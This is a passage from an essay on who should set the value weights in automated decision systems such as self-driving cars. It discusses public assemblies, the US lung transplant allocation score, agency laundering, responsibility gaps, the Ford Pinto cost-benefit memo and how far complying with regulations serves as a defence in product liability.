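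Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) opposes calls for broad and direct public participation in decisions about AI. Among other objections, it argues that such participation duplicates existing institutions and that its heavy demands on people's time and resources can produce injustice. For example, someone with two jobs is less likely to attend an assembly than someone with none. Organisers can partly meet this objection by paying members and covering childcare, but no country could hold an assembly for every automated system.

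Small assemblies can also miss small groups. If 2 percent of the population cycle every day, an assembly of 100 people selected purely by lot has about a 13 percent chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places, but then they have to decide which groups matter. Assemblies are easier to justify when they advise and others decide. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018.

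The people exposed to a risk have the most direct claim to supply the weights, especially if, like cyclists, they get nothing in return. The people who make decisions about automated cars may also shift the burden onto people outside the cars. In the interview with Justice Everywhere, Himmelreich criticises proposals that cyclists carry transponders so that self-driving cars can detect them, comparing this to a clothing company that tells customers to lose weight because it can't make enough sizes.

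But almost everyone, including passengers, is exposed to some risk. Suppose cyclists are 5 percent of road users and bear 30 percent of the serious harm. They would have 5 percent of the votes if everyone counted equally and 30 percent if votes were proportional to harm. A united majority would outvote them either way. Giving cyclists all the votes would let them set a passenger's weight close to zero.

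A better way to honour their claim is to give them protection that doesn't depend on winning a vote. The law could require, for instance, that automated cars expose cyclists to no more risk than human drivers do now. Other suppliers could then set the weights, as long as the results stayed within that limit.

### How the US lung score got its weights

The American score for lung transplant candidates shows how several of these suppliers can share the work of supplying weights. The table lists what earns points towards each of the score's five goals in the version that took effect in March 2023.

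| Goal | Share of the score | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | A higher risk of dying within a year without a transplant |
| Survival after a transplant | 25% | Longer expected survival over the first five years |
| Patient access | 25% | Being under 18 (20%) or having donated an organ while alive (5%) |
| Biological disadvantages | 15% | A blood type, height or immune system that makes a match harder to find (5% each) |
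| Placement efficiency | 10% | Being closer to the donor, which makes transport easier and cheaper |

Congress created the legal framework for the network, OPTN, in 1984. Federal regulations require it to make the best use of donated organs and to keep a patient's chances from depending on where they live any more than necessary. They also call for a board on which about half the members are transplant doctors and at least a quarter are patients, donors or their relatives. Neither Congress nor the regulations set the percentages in the table.

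OPTN ran a public exercise in 2020 to help set the weights. It used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons between two goals at a time. Suppose someone says that survival on the waiting list matters twice as much as patient access and four times as much as efficiency. The three weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57, 29 and 14 percent. If the same person also says that access matters five times as much as efficiency, the answers conflict, because the first two imply that it matters only twice as much. The method finds the weights that best fit all three answers and measures how inconsistent the answers are.

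The exercise informed the weights but didn't determine them. OPTN's lung committee also simulated how different weights would affect deaths and transplant rates, and published a proposal for public comment. The board approved the proposal in December 2021. One large change gave equal weight to survival before and after a transplant, whereas the previous score had counted urgency on the waiting list twice as heavily as survival after a transplant.

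Taking part in the exercise was voluntary, so its results reflect the views of people who already cared about transplantation rather than the public. The doctors on the board also have their own interests, since regulators and patients judge transplant hospitals partly by how long their patients survive. Patients could comment and had seats, but fewer than the doctors. Still, each stage was a chance to correct the one before it, and outsiders could see the final numbers.

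OPTN first corrected the new score within months. People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any type. The old system had given priority to patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's. The new score put all compatible patients on one list, so more type O lungs went to patients of other blood types, who had other options. Monitoring showed that type O candidates were at a disadvantage, and in September 2023 OPTN gave them more points.

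The share for biological disadvantages stayed at 15 percent. OPTN had already decided that patients who are hard to match deserved help, but the first version of the points gave type O patients too little. A supplier who could set the five percentages, but couldn't see results by blood type or change the points, could not have fixed this.

### Whether outsiders should set more than the weights

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that outsiders should have a say at every stage of building an AI system, starting with whether anyone should build it for a given use at all. Later decisions concern which data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to use, what to train the model to optimise, how to align it with people's values, when it is good enough to release, and how to guide its behaviour once it is running. They say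 that a few people inside companies currently make most of these decisions.

Bachmann and colleagues treat each stage as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Stakeholders who want a system tested before its release could select a short list of measures with a voting method that represents different groups fairly. They could then set the pass mark for each measure, such as the share of cyclists that a detector may miss, by taking the median of their answers, which limits the effect of exaggerated ones. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method that chooses the measures and the pass marks together and guarantees fairness.

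Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests for finished systems that accept outside input. One checks for "participation", the condition that nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences. An auditor could run a system many times with and without the cyclists' stated preferences, and count how often the cyclists would prefer the result without them. This kind of test would suit language models, which have no readable weights. But Bachmann and colleagues haven't tried it on a real system, and it would need a reliable way to tell which of two results a group prefers.

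The case for going beyond the weights is strong. A detector can discard a cyclist before any weight applies, and EPA removed health benefits from its totals without changing the value it assigned to a life. Some demands can't be expressed as weights. Residents who don't want automated cars on the street outside a school want to rule out a use, and they can't express that by choosing a value for a child's injury.

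However, Himmelreich's objections about duplication and cost apply fully to involving everyone at every stage. Bachmann and colleagues accept that the details of a model's architecture are too technical for most people to vote on. They suggest that people could instead vote on properties they care about, such as bias or energy use, and that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public.

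Basl and Behrends show that choosing the mix of training data is an ethical decision, but a legislature would probably make it badly because the effects are hard to predict. It could more sensibly require that a car detect cyclists as reliably as it detects other cars, and let engineers find the data that achieves this. Outsiders would then set the weights and also decide which uses to permit, which harms must count, how much risk is too much, and what results the system must achieve.

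They would also have to decide how much say each group gets at each stage. Bachmann and colleagues think that the people most affected by a decision may deserve more influence over it, and that a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, should settle how much. Someone must then choose the council's members. In a democracy, an elected legislature can do this. It has its own faults, but it doesn't need another council to authorise it.

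## Who answers for the outcome when the weights come from outside

A manufacturer whose car has injured someone may say that the regulator chose the weights and the car followed them. Under the responsibility claim, that defense clears the manufacturer, but "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and deserving moral blame. A regulator could deserve blame for a crash while the manufacturer owes compensation.

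### What a recorded weight can show

The first argument for the claim is that investigators can test whether a weight changed the outcome, which they can't do for a human driver who swerved in a panic. Suppose a regulator has set the cyclist's weight at 2, and the car takes manoeuvre A and crashes, injuring its passenger. If investigators rerun the calculation with a weight of 1 and find that the car would have taken B, then the regulator's decision to favour cyclists made the difference.

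Having legislators set the weights and engineers build the decision procedure, as Aliman, Kester and colleagues proposed in 2019, also lets each party answer for what it understands. Legislators can't check a neural network, and engineers have no mandate to decide how much a cyclist's injury counts. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) treats responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour. On that view the division makes sense, because legislators who expect to be blamed for bad weights have a reason to choose them carefully.

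However, the rerun shows only that the weight was one cause. Changing the risk estimates or the choice rule might also change the manoeuvre. Blame isn't a fixed amount, so a regulator can deserve a lot of it without the builder deserving less. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues themselves hold that people who delegate decisions to a machine remain responsible for designing and overseeing it.

### Hiding behind someone else's decision

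Delegation can also be a way to avoid questions. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", and say it happens when someone meets five conditions:

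- They are morally responsible for some matter.
- They give another person, process or machine a causal part in it.
- They present that part as neutral, reliable or otherwise morally respectable.
- This obscures how far they caused the result themselves.
- They therefore fail to account properly for something they are responsible for.

A manufacturer would meet all five if it wanted its cars to favour passengers, surveyed only its own customers, and told an injured cyclist that "the public" had chosen the weights. Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, defended the company's higher fares at busy times in a similar way: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price". Rubel and colleagues reply that Uber designed the scheme and used forecasts of high fares to attract drivers, whose arrival then made those fares less likely. The people a company surveys may also be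 blamed for the outcome. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that designers can scapegoat the people an algorithm affects by giving them a false impression of control.

The argument assumes that being responsible means owing other people an account of one's reasons. A defender of the responsibility claim can accept this and reply that honest delegation isn't laundering, and Rubel and colleagues agree. If the chair had set up the committee out of a commitment to democratic decisions, the chair would have to explain only that choice, even if the outcome was predictable. So a manufacturer that loads a regulator's weights isn't laundering, provided it still accounts for the parts it wrote.

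Rubel and colleagues find a model for this in the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had consulted a commercial risk score. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores but required them to give independent reasons for their sentences.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control and foresee, and the maker, owner and user of a machine that changes its own rules as it runs may lack that control. One of his examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

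Rubel and colleagues answer by looking at earlier decisions. If the manufacturer sold the toy without properly testing whether it could knock over a toddler, it is responsible for that decision, however unpredictable the toy's movements were. They leave open whether responsibility gaps really exist, but observe that a company could launder its agency by claiming one.

Adjustable value weights make a gap in responsibility less likely in a vehicle planner, because anyone with access can read them. They help less with a language model that follows the value weights it is given inconsistently. A hospital couldn't predict each of the model's decisions, but it could test how often the model departs from those weights, and it would be answerable if it used the model without testing this.

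In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that no single contribution seems to have determined the outcome. If people are to blame only for what they could have prevented, perhaps none of them is to blame.

Jiang and Naumov (2025) reply in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that someone can be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for an outcome. Suppose two factories on a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. Factory A dumps its waste, and then factory B, knowing this, does the same. Neither is responsible for the fish's deaths, because A couldn't have stopped B from polluting, and by the time B acted, it was too late to save the fish. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible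 if it had killed them. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a fixed number of parties act once each, in order, someone is always responsible, either for the outcome or for a lack of responsibility at some level above it.

This applies to the earlier example, in which a regulator doubles the weight given to the cyclist and nobody tells the team that set the detection cut-off. The regulator may not know that a cut-off exists, and the team may not know that the weight has changed. Whoever organised the work could have made it someone's job to pass on the change, and is responsible for the failure to do so. But the theorem doesn't measure how much blame that person deserves, and real companies revise their software repeatedly instead of acting once.

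### Officials who carry out other people's policies

Thompson's 1985 article *The Possibility of Administrative Ethics* deals with the excuse closest to the builder's. Under what Thompson calls the ethic of neutrality, civil servants should carry out their superiors' policies without applying their own moral principles, because they have no democratic mandate and government would break down if each of them followed a private conscience. Officials who can't accept a policy should resign, and those who stay aren't to blame for it.

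Thompson objected that officials constantly use their own discretion, so they are never just instruments. Someone who knows what a policy will do and stays to carry it out has also made a choice. Ignorance or a lack of real alternatives can reduce the blame, but holding the office can't.

The democratic worry behind neutrality is still serious, since few citizens would want engineers to overrule a legislature's weights whenever they disagreed. But Thompson's argument doesn't require that, because people can be answerable for helping to carry out a policy without having the right to replace it with their own. Besides obeying or resigning, they can object internally, ask for other work or protest in public. The argument applies especially to builders, who have a great deal of discretion in choosing the harm scale, the predictor and the rule.

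### The Ford Pinto and the official value of a life

The best-known dispute about a borrowed value concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. Mother Jones reported in *Pinto Madness* (1977) that Ford had delayed cheap improvements for eight years because they were unprofitable according to a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. The magazine printed the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

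| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing the vehicles | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to the summary of his findings in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged 'Ford'*, the memo covered American cars in general, not just the Pinto. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and didn't compare the cost of safety with the cost of lawsuits. Ford prepared it in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, which was considering a new rule. The $200,000 value was rounded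 from the $200,725 that NHTSA had published in 1972, although Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, traces it to typical court awards.

The memo also came too late to explain the crash that made the Pinto notorious. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes crash tests in which the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour, and changes costing $15.30 per car that would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38. Engineers signed off their parts to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs, up to a vice president. Two senior engineers who knew about the problem told a colleague that they were powerless to change the design. The court nonetheless held that people with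 managerial authority had decided to go ahead, knowing the test results. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

The $200,000 figure came from an official source, but that did little for Ford's reputation. According to Viscusi, lawyers used the rollover memo in court to portray the company as callous. The California Court of Appeal condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", but it relied on the crash tests, the cheap remedies and other internal reports. Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford Pinto’* therefore overstates the case when it says that Grimshaw won punitive damages because Ford had done a cost-benefit calculation at all.

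Viscusi's experiments suggest that using an official figure can increase the penalty. Mock jurors read about a company that had declined to spend $40 million on a design change that would have prevented ten deaths. When the company had done no analysis, 85 percent wanted punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When it had done an analysis, the share who wanted punitive damages was no lower, and the awards were larger. The median was $3.5 million when the company had valued each life at $800,000, based on court awards, and $10 million when it had used NHTSA's value at the time, $3 million.

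Viscusi thinks jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and tried to exceed it. If so, the larger award doesn't mean they blamed the company more for using the government's number. But using that number didn't excuse the company in their eyes.

Whether using the regulator's number excuses Ford depends on the accusation. Ford could fairly answer the charge that it had invented an insultingly low price for life, because it had used the regulator's value in a submission to the regulator. But that value was an old-style "cost of death", not a measure of what people would pay to be safer. Ford's calculation would have favoured the change at any value above about $690,000 per death. Viscusi applies a value of $7 million, in 2000 prices, to a similar General Motors memo, which would have been about $1.8 million in 1973, well above that threshold. A company that adopts an official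 number without asking what it measures shares responsibility for the result. The number was no excuse for the design of the Pinto's fuel tank, because no regulator had told Ford to put the tank there or to leave it unprotected.

Punishing companies for writing down their trade-offs may, however, discourage them from keeping records. Viscusi points to General Motors, which in 2014 recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch linked to at least 13 deaths. The 315-page report of the investigation the company commissioned mentions no safety studies of the switch, and staff had instructions to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi attributes both to the earlier verdicts. He is inferring this, and companies have other reasons to avoid awkward records, but it is a problem for the responsibility claim, which relies on builders and suppliers keeping honest records.

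### One crash and four possible faults

Suppose a car takes manoeuvre B and seriously injures a cyclist. B carried a risk of 0.003 for the passenger and 0.006 for the cyclist, while manoeuvre A would have carried 0.010 and 0.002. Investigators consider four possible faults, each of which would have made the car choose B when it should have chosen A.

| Fault | What went wrong | Car's totals for A and B | What they should have been |
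|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weight | The regulator set the cyclist's weight at 1, but a fair weight was 2 | 0.012 and 0.009 | 0.014 and 0.015 |
| Bad estimate | The weight was 2, but the software halved every cyclist's risk | 0.012 and 0.009 | 0.014 and 0.015 |
| Missing harm | The weight was 2, but the software ignored a 0.002 risk under B that the cyclist would dodge the car and be hit by other traffic | 0.014 and 0.011 | 0.014 and 0.015 |
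| Unsuitable rule | The regulator wanted to rule out any manoeuvre with a cyclist's risk above 0.005 if another was available, but the software accepted only weights, so it settled for 1 | 0.012 and 0.009 | B ruled out |

The bad weight and the bad estimate produce identical totals, so investigators can't tell from the car's behaviour which one occurred. They need a record of the estimates as well as the weights.

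The regulator bears most of the moral responsibility for the bad weight. The manufacturer shares it if it could see that the weight was unfair and didn't object. The cyclist may still have nobody to sue, because the United States government is generally immune from lawsuits over policy judgments, and the manufacturer may argue that it did what the regulator required.

**The bad estimate** is the builder's responsibility, as in the earlier example of the same software error. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a properly calibrated predictor would be strong evidence that such a design existed. The European Union's product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The cyclist would also have to prove that the fault caused the injury. B tripled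 the cyclist's risk, so about two in three such injuries would not have happened under A. That should satisfy a court that asks whether the fault probably caused the injury.

**The missing harm** is the responsibility of whoever drew up the list. If the builder did, it is responsible in much the same way as for a bad estimate. If the regulator did, the builder may still be at fault, because it has the crash data and is more likely to notice what the list omits. It should at least tell the regulator, and add the harm itself if the rules allow.

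Responsibility for an unsuitable decision rule depends on what the builder disclosed. If the builder claimed that a list of weights could express any policy, it misled the regulator and is responsible for the gap between the policy the regulator wanted and the one the weights could express. If it explained that its software couldn't enforce a limit on risk and the regulator approved the car anyway, they share the responsibility. A product liability court would focus less on what the regulator wanted than on whether a car with such a limit was feasible and safer.

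The responsibility claim is therefore most plausible in the case of a bad weight, and even then it doesn't always absolve the builder. Product liability also applies mainly to manufacturers, so a taxi company that chose its own weights might have to be sued for negligence instead. AIhub reports that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

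### How far compliance is a defence

If manufacturers could be liable for using weights that the law required, they would have a reason to choose whichever weights juries preferred, and juries would in effect set the weights. Juries are badly placed to do that because they see one injured person and a cheap remedy, but not the people whom the same design protected. Viscusi quotes a judge who said of an escalator case that the injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability".

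Safety standards are often only minimums, though, and they can be out of date. The Center for Auto Safety (2013) points out that Ford had to recall Pintos made from 1971 to 1976 even though they met the federal fuel-system standard that applied to them. It also reports that NHTSA had counted 38 Pinto fire crashes and 26 deaths from fire by the time the agency issued its defect report in May 1978. In Grimshaw, the court justified punitive damages partly on the ground that government standards had failed to protect consumers adequately.

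In American law, meeting a federal vehicle standard generally helps a manufacturer's defence but doesn't settle the case. In *Miles v. Ford*, about a seat belt that had let a passenger slide out, a Texas court overturned a punitive award because NHTSA had found similar belts acceptable. Federal rules occasionally block a claim. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit against Honda for not fitting an airbag, because the government had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. European law gives manufacturers a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. This is usually read to protect a company that had to use a weight of 1, but not one that could have chosen 2.

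Viscusi would extend the protection to a company's risk analysis if it followed federal procedures and used the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. Plaintiffs then couldn't introduce the analysis to show callousness. A company that rejected a safety feature despite finding it worth the cost would get no protection. This would encourage companies to keep records, but the protection should also depend on whether the company's risk estimates were honest, since an official value for each death doesn't help if the predicted number of deaths is wrong.

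The Supreme Court set out a better model in 1988, in a case about a military helicopter whose escape hatch trapped its co-pilot under water. A contractor isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. Applied to cars, this rule would protect a manufacturer from blame for the bad weight if it had given the regulator the relevant facts. It wouldn't protect the manufacturer from blame for a bad estimate, because a car that made one wouldn't have met the specification.

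None of this compensates a cyclist injured because of a bad weight. In Britain, that is handled separately under a 2018 act. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to wait while regulators and manufacturers argue. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### Weights a builder thinks are unjust

A builder that disagrees with a weight should first make sure the supplier understands its consequences. In a million encounters like the one above, a cyclist's weight of 1 would lead to about 6,000 injured cyclists and 3,000 injured passengers, and a weight of 2 would lead to about 2,000 injured cyclists and 10,000 injured passengers. Legislators who see these numbers may change their minds, or the builder may. If they still disagree, the builder should generally use the legislature's weight and say publicly why it thinks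 another would be better. Reasonable people can defend either weight, and a car company has no special authority to choose between them.

A manufacturer should refuse to build the car if a government tells it to use very unjust weights, such as giving cyclists no weight at all or counting people differently by race. Porter and colleagues hold that an organisation shouldn't assign an engineer a task that conflicts with the engineer's moral or legal duties, and the same reasoning applies to a company that takes instructions from a government.

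Helping to build the car doesn't become acceptable because somebody else may build it anyway, though that is the usual defense. Refusing can do less good if others would step in, but if few companies have the necessary skills, a refusal could delay or stop the policy. Because the legislature remains free to find another supplier, refusing gives the company less power over public policy than it might seem to.

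Individual engineers have less power than their employers and more to lose. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified against the company in the Grimshaw case after Ford had ended his employment. It would be harsh to blame a junior engineer for not taking that risk, but much less harsh to blame a chief engineer who never objected in writing. Companies can make objecting easier by giving engineers a way to report concerns to someone with no role in approving the design.

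A builder should not accept the weight and then secretly change it. Suppose the regulator specifies a weight of 1, but the manufacturer is convinced that this is unfair to cyclists and uses 2. The car then takes A, which raises the passenger's risk from 0.003 to 0.010. If a passenger is hurt, the published record will wrongly name the regulator as the source of that trade-off, and the people who chose it will not have to defend it.
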